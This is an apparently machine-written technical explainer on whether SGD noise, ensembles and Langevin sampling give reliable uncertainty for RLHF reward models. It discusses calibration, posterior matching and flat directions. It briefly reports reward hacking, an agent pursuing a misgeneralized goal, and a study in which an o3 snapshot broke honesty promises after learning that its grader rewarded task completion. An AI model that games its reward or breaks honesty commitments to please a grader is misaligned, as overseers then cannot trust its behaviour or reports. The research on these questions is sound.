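# Can training noise give trustworthy uncertainty about a model's learned values?

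## What it means to be uncertain about a learned reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train the reward model on judgements, by people or other AI systems, about which of two responses is better. They then use the scores to train a second network, the policy, which produces the responses. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to shape how language models behave. The scores rest on limited data and contain errors, and a policy under enough training pressure can learn to score highly without doing what anyone wanted, which is called reward hacking.

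An error bar on each score would show which scores are unreliable, so that a system could decline to act or pass the case to a person. Several methods that take little compute estimate error bars from randomness in training or prediction. Some retrain the network from different random starting weights, and others switch off random parts of it. Both then measure how much the score varies. How much to trust the error bar depends first on what it measures.

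### From choices to scores

Suppose a child asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. Answer A is four plain sentences, answer B is a page on Rayleigh scattering, and a rater picks A. A typical training set holds tens of thousands of such choices and not a single score, so something has to turn choices into scores. Usually that is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 which Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, associate with matching players in games. Each player has a hidden strength, and the gap between two strengths fixes the odds of a win. For answers, with r standing for the score:

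p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the following quantity small on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the rater chose A and the network scores A higher than B by 2.2, the loss is about 0.11. If the network wrongly scores B higher by 0.6, the loss is about 1.04, and the update raises A's score relative to B's much more strongly.

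A value function is a network that predicts the total future reward from a state or an action. Given half an answer about the sky, for example, it would predict the score of the finished answer.

This recipe produces no error bar. The 0.90 is a probability about a rater's choice, and it doesn't measure how far the gap of 2.2 would have moved had the data been different. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a reward model that outputs one number under the Bradley-Terry loss provides no uncertainty. They add that the usual labels lose information, since a pair that people would split 51 to 49 and a pair they would split 99 to 1 can both be recorded as a win for A.

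### Preferences, training runs and goals

"Uncertainty about learned values" can refer to three quite different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One kind of uncertainty is about what people prefer, given the data. Bayesian statistics describes it fully, using a prior and a posterior. The prior is a probability distribution over the network's parameters before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution after the data, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed choices. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Its prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which treats no feature as more important than another, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. A wide posterior means that many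 different reward functions fit the same choices. The paper added comparisons over five rounds, and the posterior narrowed each time. Uncertainty that shrinks with more data is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves, such as two careful raters disagreeing about the same pair, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

Another is variation between training runs. Training on the same data with the same code but a different random seed produces a somewhat different network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the seeds. On the two tasks with preference data, the models' accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the training data had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But their scores diverged on responses from a policy tuned to score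 well on one of the models.

The last kind is uncertainty about what a trained policy pursues. A policy can come out of training with a goal that differs from the reward it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration, using a video game in which the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent had two parts, a policy and a value function. When the researchers moved the coin, the policy generally ignored it and ran right, and the value function gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they then made the wall permeable, the value function peaked just before the wall, but the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases. Even an accurate error bar on that value function would not have measured uncertainty about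 what the policy was pursuing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents, some describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and others a grader that rewards honesty. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time after the first kind of document and 9% after the second. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers note that a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended aim behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Bayesian methods have the same limitation. Bou and colleagues used comparisons between outputs of a language model trained to be less toxic and outputs of its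 untrained counterpart, so their posterior concerns the trained model's objective. It can only separate objectives that lead to different outputs on the prompts tested.

### What the noise reaches

Methods based on noise hold the dataset fixed and vary something else, so they directly measure variation between training runs. They measure uncertainty about people's preferences only if the random draws at least approximately follow the posterior, the prior is reasonable, and the Bradley-Terry formula is a fair description of how raters choose. Even then, they do not measure uncertainty about the policy's goal.

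The gap between the first two is measurable. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, divided epistemic uncertainty into a part from the training procedure and a part from the training data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, build on that division with a standard identity:

total variance = average over datasets of (variance across seeds) + variance across datasets of (average over seeds)

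Retraining on one dataset estimates a single instance of the first term and leaves out the second. To measure how much is missing, researchers drew 20 fresh datasets from an artificial curve with known noise, taken from earlier work, and trained 10 networks on each. An ensemble of 10 networks trained on one dataset gave a lower variance estimate than this reference, as did every other method they tried, including approximate Bayesian methods and ensembles trained on resampled data.

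A strict Bayesian could fairly object that a posterior isn't meant to match the spread over imaginary datasets, but that objection doesn't so easily answer a second result in the same work. One stretch of the curve had almost no noise but was hard to learn, and all the networks got it wrong in much the same way. The ensemble gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty there and attributed the error to noise in the data. The same could happen with a reward model. If hurried raters favoured confident-sounding answers, every retrained network would learn that preference, their predictions would be similar, and the error bar would be narrow. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, which seems right for rewards too.

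### Splitting the uncertainty about one pair

Return to the two answers about the sky, and suppose that one of these methods yields three versions of the reward model. They differ on how far A beats B:

| Version | r(A) − r(B) | p(A preferred to B) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The average probability is 0.65. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a probability p, it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has the maximum, 0.69 nats. The averaged prediction has an entropy of about 0.65 nats, which is the total uncertainty about what a rater would pick.

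The total is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the average of the three entropies in the table, 0.53 nats. Someone who knew which version was correct would still be this unsure of the rater's choice, on average. The epistemic part is the remaining 0.12 nats. It equals the mutual information between the choice and the parameters, which is how much learning the correct version would reduce uncertainty about the choice, on average.

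If three versions all put the gap at 0.61, the average probability is again 0.65 and the total uncertainty is again 0.65 nats, but the epistemic part is zero because the versions agree that raters would split roughly two to one. Collecting more comparisons would be sensible when the versions disagree, as they do in the table, but would waste money here. The average probability is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to collect more.

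There is reason to be cautious about splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherences in the measures of both parts and questioned whether the two should add up. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, if parents pick answer A and physicists pick answer B, a reward model without information about the rater will treat the disagreement as noise, while a model given the rater's occupation could learn to predict it.

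How much of the uncertainty counts as epistemic also depends on the formula. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty methods on reward models, makes the common assumption that each answer has one fixed true reward and all the randomness is in the rater's choice. Uncertainty about the reward is then epistemic by definition. Other researchers let the reward itself vary at random, which flattens the sigmoid towards 0.5 and makes some of the uncertainty aleatoric. The 0.53 nats is also only as reliable as the three versions that produced it, because an error they all share can be counted in it as noise, as the curve-fitting experiment showed.

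### The arbitrary constant

The example used gaps between scores because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. One network might score the two answers 3 and 1, and another 13 and 11. Both put the probability that a rater prefers A at 0.88, and both fit the data equally well. The standard deviation of A's score across the two networks is about 7, but this reflects only the arbitrary offset between their scores, rather than any disagreement about which answer raters prefer.

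Adding the same constant to the learned reward of every response to a prompt does no harm when there is only one network. Under the usual RLHF objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's learned reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The added constant multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

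Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the median or minimum of several networks' scores is meaningless if the networks end up with different constants. In the example above, the minimum would always come from the first network. They add a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the loss, which pulls each pair of scores towards being centred on zero. After exact centring, both networks in the example give +1 and −1, so the spread is zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for two of its ensembles and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Measuring the spread of the gap between two answers' scores avoids the problem, because the constants cancel exactly. However, this requires a second answer, which may not be available when a system needs an error bar on a single response.

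A reward model's score for a single response is not the probability that the response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for any application that needs trustworthy confidence estimates from a reward model.

### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A reward model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, across all pairs where it gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.8, raters choose that answer 80% of the time. Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, testers sort predictions into bins by stated probability, then average the absolute gaps between each bin's average prediction and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. *RewardUQ* also defines versions of ECE for intervals.

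Someone deciding which cases to send to a person needs errors to receive higher uncertainty than correct predictions. A common measure of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen error receives higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A reward model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from errors, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 pairs, and is right on 700 of them, has an ECE of zero. But its uncertainty is useless for finding the 300 errors because it is the same for every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a second model is also right on 700 pairs, but assigns its favoured answer a probability of 0.99 on each of those and 0.95 on each of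 the 300 it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold at 0.97 would catch every mistake. But it is badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.29 if the two values fall in separate bins and 0.28 if they share one.

The second model is easier to repair. Rescaling its probabilities on fresh labelled data would fix the calibration without changing their order, but rescaling can't give the first model the information it lacks. Bou and colleagues found something close to the first case. With smaller language models, their inferred reward sometimes gave reliable probabilities but ranked texts poorly, and they describe it as "calibrated but uninformative".

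All of these checks concern choices between pairs, because nobody ever observes a true reward. The true preference probability usually can't be observed either, since a rater's pick is only one draw from it, so testers have to pool many pairs into bins and compare averages. Opposite errors can cancel within a bin, so a reward model that is overconfident about medical answers and underconfident about jokes may look fine when a bin mixes the two. A good result on pairs also doesn't show how far off the score of a single answer is.

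Experiments with a stand-in for the human rater can partly address that last question. Bou and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so they could check predictions about individual texts as well as pairs. Across the model sizes they tested on that task, calibration was consistently better for pairs than for individual texts.

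## Whether mini-batch noise in SGD samples from a posterior

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. Each step uses a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The batch is only a sample of the dataset, so every step contains some random error. If the step size never shrinks, the parameters approach a minimum of the loss and then keep jittering around it.

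In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) asked whether the jitter that mini-batch noise causes in the weights could stand in for draws from the posterior. If it could, a developer could get error bars on a reward model with little extra computation, by saving the weights periodically late in training, scoring a response with each saved copy, and measuring the spread of the scores.

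### Where the jitter settles

Write θ for the parameters, N for the number of training examples, S for the batch size and ε for the learning rate, which scales each step. The loss L(θ) is the average over examples of minus the log probability of the observed label, plus a small term for the prior. With that choice, the posterior is proportional to e^(−N·L(θ)). Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions:

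1. The random error in a batch gradient is Gaussian, with covariance C/S.
2. C is the same everywhere in the region that SGD visits.
3. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
4. The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl, ½θᵀAθ, with its minimum at zero. The matrix A holds the curvatures, and all of them are positive.

High curvature means that the loss rises steeply as a parameter leaves its best value, so the data pin that parameter down. In the bowl the gradient is Aθ, and one step turns θ into (I − εA)θ plus noise with covariance (ε²/S)C. If the parameters had covariance Σ before the step, they have this covariance after it:

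(I − εA) Σ (I − εA) + (ε²/S) C

Once the distribution has settled, a further step leaves it unchanged, so this expression equals Σ. Multiply it out, cancel Σ on both sides and divide by ε. One of the remaining terms, εAΣA, is negligible under the third assumption. Dropping it leaves

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) C

SGD's iterates therefore settle into a Gaussian centered on the minimum, with covariance Σ. Under the fourth assumption, the posterior is also a Gaussian centered on the minimum, with covariance A⁻¹/N. SGD samples from the posterior exactly when the two covariances are equal.

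Mandt and colleagues chose the learning rate that brings them closest, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions. With D parameters, and leaving out constants, the quantity to minimise is

(εN/2S) Tr(C) − D log(ε/S)

Here Tr(C), the trace of C, is the sum of the gradient's variances over all the parameters. The first term grows when the jitter is too wide and the second when it is too narrow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate:

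ε* = 2 (S/N) × D / Tr(C)

With a single parameter, SGD's variance is εC/(2SA) and the posterior's is 1/(NA). Setting them equal cancels the curvature A and gives a learning rate of ε = 2S/(NC). For 60,000 training pairs, batches of 64 and C = 1, that rate is 2 × 64 / 60,000, or about 0.0021. The standard deviation of the jitter grows with the square root of the learning rate, so it is about 2.2 times too large at a rate of 0.01 and about 15 times too small at 0.00001.

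Developers choose learning rates that produce a good model quickly, so they have no reason to choose 0.0021. Most also lower the rate towards zero during training, which shrinks the jitter towards a single point even when there was little data.

### A direction that the data barely constrain

Measuring Tr(C) and holding the rate at ε* would correct the overall width but not the shape. Mandt and colleagues show that C equals A if the model is correct and the dataset is large. The covariance equation then has the solution Σ = (ε/2S) I, where I is the identity matrix, so SGD spreads equally in every direction, while the posterior is widest in the directions with the lowest curvature, where the data constrain the parameters least.

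Take two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, again with 60,000 pairs and batches of 64. The best single rate is about 0.0042, and the standard deviations are:

| Direction | Curvature | Posterior | SGD | Error of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 1 | 0.0041 | 0.0057 | 1.4 times too wide |
| Flat | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.0057 | 7 times too narrow |

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, and the flat direction is the weight on the number of footnotes. In 4% of the training pairs, one answer has one more footnote than the other, and in the rest the counts are equal. If raters' choices are close to even, the curvature along this weight is about 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, as in the table. Suppose training sets the weight to 0.04. An error in that weight changes almost nothing on pairs like the training pairs.

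A policy then starts writing answers with ten footnotes, and each scores 0.4 higher than an answer with none. The posterior standard deviation of that bonus is 0.41, so the true effect of footnotes could easily be zero. The SGD jitter gives a standard deviation of 0.057, which makes the bonus look certain, at about seven standard deviations from zero. This is the worst place to underestimate uncertainty, because a policy in training drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates, and overrating is most likely where the data were thin.

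The jitter has the right shape when C is the same in every direction. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) makes the same point: SGD would simulate the standard physical process for sampling a posterior if the gradient covariance were constant and proportional to the identity matrix. (SGLD, or Langevin dynamics, adds noise of that kind on purpose.)

### Repairing the shape

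A separate learning rate for each direction can compensate for uneven noise. Mandt and colleagues replace ε with a matrix H, called a preconditioner, and find that the best choice is

H* = (2S/N) C⁻¹

The covariance equation becomes HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/S) HCH. Substituting H* gives the solution Σ = A⁻¹/N, which is the posterior exactly. They tested this on linear and logistic regressions with between 3 and 11 features, and measured the KL divergence from the posterior:

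| SGD with | Wine ratings | Protein structure | Skin segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one learning rate | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| one rate per parameter | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| the full matrix | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |

The full matrix works very well, far better than anything that needs less compute or memory. But it has an entry for every pair of parameters, so the matrix for a reward model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries.

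A second obstacle would remain even with more memory. C is an average over one gradient per training example, so 60,000 examples can produce noise in at most 60,000 independent directions. In a billion-parameter model, more than 99.99% of directions therefore receive no noise at any given setting of the parameters, so C has no inverse. Mandt and colleagues assumed that C has full rank, meaning noise in every direction, and suggested adding a little artificial noise to ensure this.

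Mandt and colleagues also show that momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, changes the overall scale of the jitter but not its shape. Adam, a common choice for large models, divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, whereas the best diagonal preconditioner would divide by the gradient variance itself. In the two-parameter example, if the directions line up with the parameters, an Adam-like scaling with the best overall learning rate would cut the error in the flat direction from sevenfold to about 2.3-fold. This improvement depends on a learning rate tuned to match the posterior and on an alignment that a large network has no reason to have.

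### What measurements of real networks show

The two-parameter example assumed C = A, but measurements on trained networks suggest a less favourable relation. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) tracked network weights late in training and found that, at various batch sizes and learning rates, they varied less in flatter directions, the opposite of what happens in a physical system at equilibrium.

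*Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes the pattern as an approximate power law, in which the variance of the weights under SGD is proportional to F⁻⁴. Here F is flatness, the width of the interval around the minimum in which the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its lowest value. If the loss is quadratic, the posterior variance is proportional to F². So in a direction twice as flat, the posterior variance is four times as large, while SGD's is about a sixteenth as large.

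The evidence isn't unanimous. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) cites work that predicted equal spread and confirmed it empirically, as well as measurements that contradict it. The paper itself studies one likely cause of the shortfall. Training code usually goes through the dataset in epochs, using every example once before repeating any. Later batches then offset the error in an earlier one, because the errors sum to zero over a whole epoch if the parameters hardly move. The parameters respond slowly in flat directions, so much of the noise cancels there, but in steep directions they respond before the later batches can offset the error.

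Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) offer another cause in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. The usual argument for C = A requires the model's probabilities to match the process that generated the labels. Each label in a training set is fixed, so the model would have to give every observed label a probability of 1, which a classifier can't reach with finite weights. In the fully connected layers they analysed, gradient noise followed a power of the curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error loss and higher for cross-entropy loss.

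The Bradley-Terry loss is a form of cross-entropy, so the higher exponents are the main concern for reward models. With an exponent of 1.5, the noise in the example's flat direction falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Even at the best single learning rate, SGD would then understate the standard deviation in that direction by a factor of about 22 instead of 7.

### Flat directions that never settle

All of this assumes that the jitter has settled. In a direction with curvature a, the effect of the starting point takes roughly 1/(εa) steps to fade. For the flat direction above, that is about 24,000 steps, or 25 passes through the 60,000 pairs. A reward model trained for one or two passes would still be close to its starting value in that direction, and its jitter would depend on the length of the run.

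Real networks have directions far flatter than that. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) analyzed the discrete SGD update without the third assumption and found two regimes. In directions with clear positive curvature, the variance levels off. In nearly flat directions, the distribution never settles and the variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, so an error bar taken from one of them depends on when training stopped. They observed the same two regimes in vision and language networks.

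They also show that the continuous approximation can fail outright. When the curvature varies from batch to batch, with mean λ and variance Γ, the continuous theory predicts a finite spread if εΓ < 2λ. The actual updates have a finite spread only if εΓ < λ(2 − ελ). Between these two limits, the variance grows exponentially, although the continuous theory predicts that it settles. Their result agrees with the continuous theory as the learning rate ε goes to zero, so this is an objection to using the theory at ordinary learning rates.

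When the curvature is exactly zero, the data don't constrain the parameter, and the posterior is as wide as the prior. SGD, however, may not spread out at all. If a network trained with squared error fits every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero and the parameters stop moving, even in directions the data don't constrain. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) solved a case of this kind in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, using networks that only multiply matrices. Each learned component settled to a single point when the labels had no noise, and to roughly the bell-shaped distribution that the older theory predicts when they did. Preference data contain plenty of disagreement, so a reward model is unlikely to collapse to a single point. But the example shows that the jitter depends on how much the labels conflict, and that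 a lack of data doesn't produce jitter by itself.

Work on inverse problems, outside machine learning, offers a practical way around this problem. *Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) tunes the learning rate to approximate a posterior, much as Mandt and colleagues did, but only for components that the data inform. It draws the rest directly from the prior. This works when one can list the uninformed components in advance, but nobody has such a list for a large reward model.

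### Rescaling and the balance of noise

A different objection comes from symmetry. The smallest possible two-layer network predicts y as u·w·x, so doubling u and halving w doesn't change its predictions. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, have the same symmetry between layers, and it often exists between two of the matrices in a transformer's attention layers.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that SGD does not wander freely among these equivalent settings. The small network shows why. Let g be the derivative of a batch's loss with respect to the product uw. One step changes u to u − εgw and w to w − εgu, and multiplying out gives

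new (u² − w²) = (1 − ε²g²) × old (u² − w²)

With small steps, the difference between u² and w² can only shrink. Gradient descent on the whole dataset stops shrinking it at the minimum, where g is zero. In SGD, batch noise keeps g away from zero, so the difference decays until u² = w². Ordinary Gaussian noise added to the gradient would instead make the parameters diffuse along the line of equivalent settings.

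With a Gaussian prior, the posterior gives positive density to every pair (u, w). SGD ends up on a curve within that plane. A curve has zero area, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite in both directions. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that using SGD to approximate a posterior may be fundamentally inappropriate when a model has symmetries.

The infinity is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a network with u = 2 and w = 3 gives the same predictions as one with both equal to √6, and failing to visit one of them does no harm to an error bar on the score. A finding about the product uw, which determines the predictions, seems more damaging. In Mandt and colleagues' formula, a higher learning rate always widens the jitter. But in the exact solution for the two-layer model, raising the ratio of learning rate to batch size eventually shrinks the spread of uw, and above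 a critical value the product collapses to zero, so a narrow spread could come from too much noise. Ziyin and colleagues accept that SGD can be a good Bayesian sampler at a small learning rate and that their solved model is minimal. They suggest removing the symmetries from the loss before using SGD as a sampler.

### The evidence that SGD is nearly Bayesian

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provided the best-known evidence on the other side in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, and their answer was "Well, almost". They compared functions instead of weights, which avoids the problem of equivalent settings. In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images. They defined a function as the list of labels that a trained network gave to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

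The researchers trained a million networks with SGD, each from new random weights, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the Bayesian probabilities, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which is what a Bayesian network becomes as its layers grow infinitely wide. The two sets of frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. The frequencies also tracked the Bayesian probabilities when the researchers used Adam and other optimisers, or other architectures and datasets.

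This match is impressive, but it has little bearing on how the weights move within one run. Every sample came from a separate training run with its own starting weights, and most runs stopped at the first epoch with no training errors, before the jitter could settle. Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the sizes of regions in parameter space. If one function occupies an enormously larger region than another, both random sampling and training from random starting points will find it more often. They note that this argument does not require a steady state, and they warn that analogies with equilibrium physics may hold only on prohibitively long time scales. Their result therefore supports retraining a network many times.

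In reward modelling, noisy labels and pretraining weaken even that support. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the SGD-trained networks. Human preferences are often at least that inconsistent. A reward model also usually starts from a pretrained language model, so repeated runs begin close together instead of spreading over the whole parameter space. The argument from region sizes therefore doesn't carry over directly.

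Theorists are still looking for a link between SGD's dynamics and the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still treats SGD as sampling a tempered posterior (one sharpened or flattened by a temperature setting), assuming that the gradient covariance changes slowly. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) drop the requirement that minima be quadratic. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some good solutions are hard to reach. The steady state they derive near a minimum corresponds to the posterior after a correction for how accessible each region is.

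To test this, they trained many small networks on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share in each cluster with an approximate posterior from SGLD. Without the correction, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. With it, the match was close, with a KL divergence of only 0.009. However, they chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory's predictions with the observed SGD solutions, and the samples were again separate networks. Their theory also assumes an approximate steady state and does not yet cover Adam.

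Even if that theory is right, raw SGD noise needs a correction that depends on the local geometry of the loss before it resembles a posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), which studies how noisy training moves among equally good solutions, notes that networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory. For now, a developer who estimates an error bar from the fluctuations in one training run cannot reliably tell how much too narrow it is in the directions that an unfamiliar response would expose.

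## Langevin dynamics, which adds noise on purpose

In plain SGD, the batches determine the noise, which is too small in directions that the data barely constrain. Langevin dynamics, an idea from physics, adds Gaussian noise of a chosen size to every parameter at every step, so that the parameters move through the posterior instead of settling near its peak. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) combined Langevin dynamics with mini-batches. The resulting method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes little more computation per step than ordinary training.

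### How the added noise produces posterior samples

As before, N is the number of training examples, S the batch size and L the average loss. One step of SGLD is

new θ = θ − (h/2) · N · ĝ + √h · ξ

Here ĝ is the gradient of the loss on a batch, h is the step size, and ξ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian for each parameter. The posterior is proportional to e^(−N·L(θ)), so N·ĝ estimates the gradient of the negative log posterior. The middle term is an ordinary SGD step with learning rate hN/2, which moves the parameters towards their most probable values. The last term moves them in a random direction.

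A single parameter with curvature A shows why the two terms have these sizes. If we ignore the batch error for now, each step's pull removes a fraction of about hNA of its current variance, and the noise adds h. The two balance when the variance equals the posterior variance, 1/(NA), whatever the value of h. A flat direction gets the same noise as a steep one but a weaker pull, so the parameters spread further there, just as the posterior does.

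Random error in the batch gradient adds a variance of h²N²C/(4S) per step, where C/S is again the variance of the batch gradient. This variance shrinks with the square of h, while the variance of the added noise shrinks only in proportion to h, so the added noise outweighs the batch error when h is small enough. Welling and Teh therefore let h fall towards zero during the run, slowly enough that the step sizes still add up to infinity and the parameters can reach any region. They argued that the samples then converge to the posterior.

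Langevin dynamics explores slowly when its steps are small. With a step size of h, a random walk moves a typical distance of √h per step, so it needs about σ²/h steps to cover a distance σ. If h is ten times smaller, the walk needs ten times as many steps. Welling and Teh conceded that the method is "not a silver bullet". In their first demonstration, which had two parameters and 100 data points, it recovered the posterior very accurately after 10,000 passes through the data.

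### The error from a fixed step

In practice many researchers hold h constant, which leaves some batch error in the samples. In one dimension the size of this error follows directly from the update. The batch gradient is Aθ plus its random error, so one step multiplies θ by (1 − hNA/2) and adds two independent sources of noise. Once the variance Σ has settled, a further step leaves it unchanged:

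Σ = (1 − hNA/2)² Σ + h²N²C/(4S) + h

Solving for Σ gives

Σ = 1/(NA) × (1 + hN²C/(4S)) / (1 − hNA/4)

The first factor is the posterior variance, and the rest makes the spread too wide. The denominator comes from moving in discrete steps. If C = A, its effect is smaller than the batch error's by a factor of N/S, which is about 940 for 60,000 pairs and batches of 64, so it hardly matters here. The excess in the numerator, α = hN²C/(4S), is what matters. α is also the ratio of the batch error's variance to the added noise's variance, and Welling and Teh advise collecting samples only when it is far below 1 in every direction.

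Mandt and colleagues also concluded that SGLD with a fixed step overstates the posterior variance. However, the correction they give, hNC/(2S) in this notation, does not follow from the update they start with and is too small by a factor of N/2, or 30,000 in this example.

Return to the two weights with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, where the flat one is the weight on footnotes. Suppose a developer accepts a variance 10% too large in the steep direction. That allows a learning rate, hN/2, of about 0.00021:

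| Direction | Excess variance | Passes through the data to forget the start |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | 10% | 5 |
| Flat | 0.1% | 500 |

If SGLD runs long enough, its spread is almost exact in the flat direction, where plain SGD's was seven times too narrow. But reward models usually train for only one or two passes over the data. If the developer starts from the trained weights and runs SGLD for two passes, the standard deviation of the footnote weight across many such runs reaches only about 9% of its posterior value. The error bar on the bonus of 0.4 for ten footnotes is then 0.037, compared with 0.057 from settled SGD jitter and 0.41 from the posterior. More sophisticated variants can shorten the run only so far. Mandt and colleagues argue, under their quadratic-bowl assumptions, that no sampler of this family yields more than one useful sample per pass.

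Experiments on small networks confirm that the step size matters greatly. In *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, Staber and Da Veiga (2022) generated 500 training sets from each of several known functions and checked how often 95% intervals contained new observations. On their first problem, where test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, SGLD's intervals contained 97% of observations at the best-calibrated step size. They contained only 71% at the step size with the most accurate predictions, which a developer tuning SGLD for accuracy alone would have chosen.

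They also found that coverage measured on a single training set varied widely, and could be close to the target by luck even when the average over training sets was far below it. This matters for reward models because a developer usually has only one set of preference data. Reducing the batch noise seemed to help. One variant occasionally stores a copy of the parameters, computes the gradient there on the full dataset, and uses it to cancel much of the error in each batch's gradient. At this variant's most accurate setting, the intervals contained 91% of observations.

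### A test against a very expensive reference

The posterior of a real network has no formula, so checking SGLD requires a better sampler. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameters as a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior. It gives the particle a random push and follows it for many small steps, using gradients from the whole dataset. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error from taking discrete steps. In the long run, the points are exact posterior samples.

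In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took more than 70,000 gradient steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The three chains together used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. A single SGD network took 500 epochs, an ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000, and each SGLD chain took 10,000.

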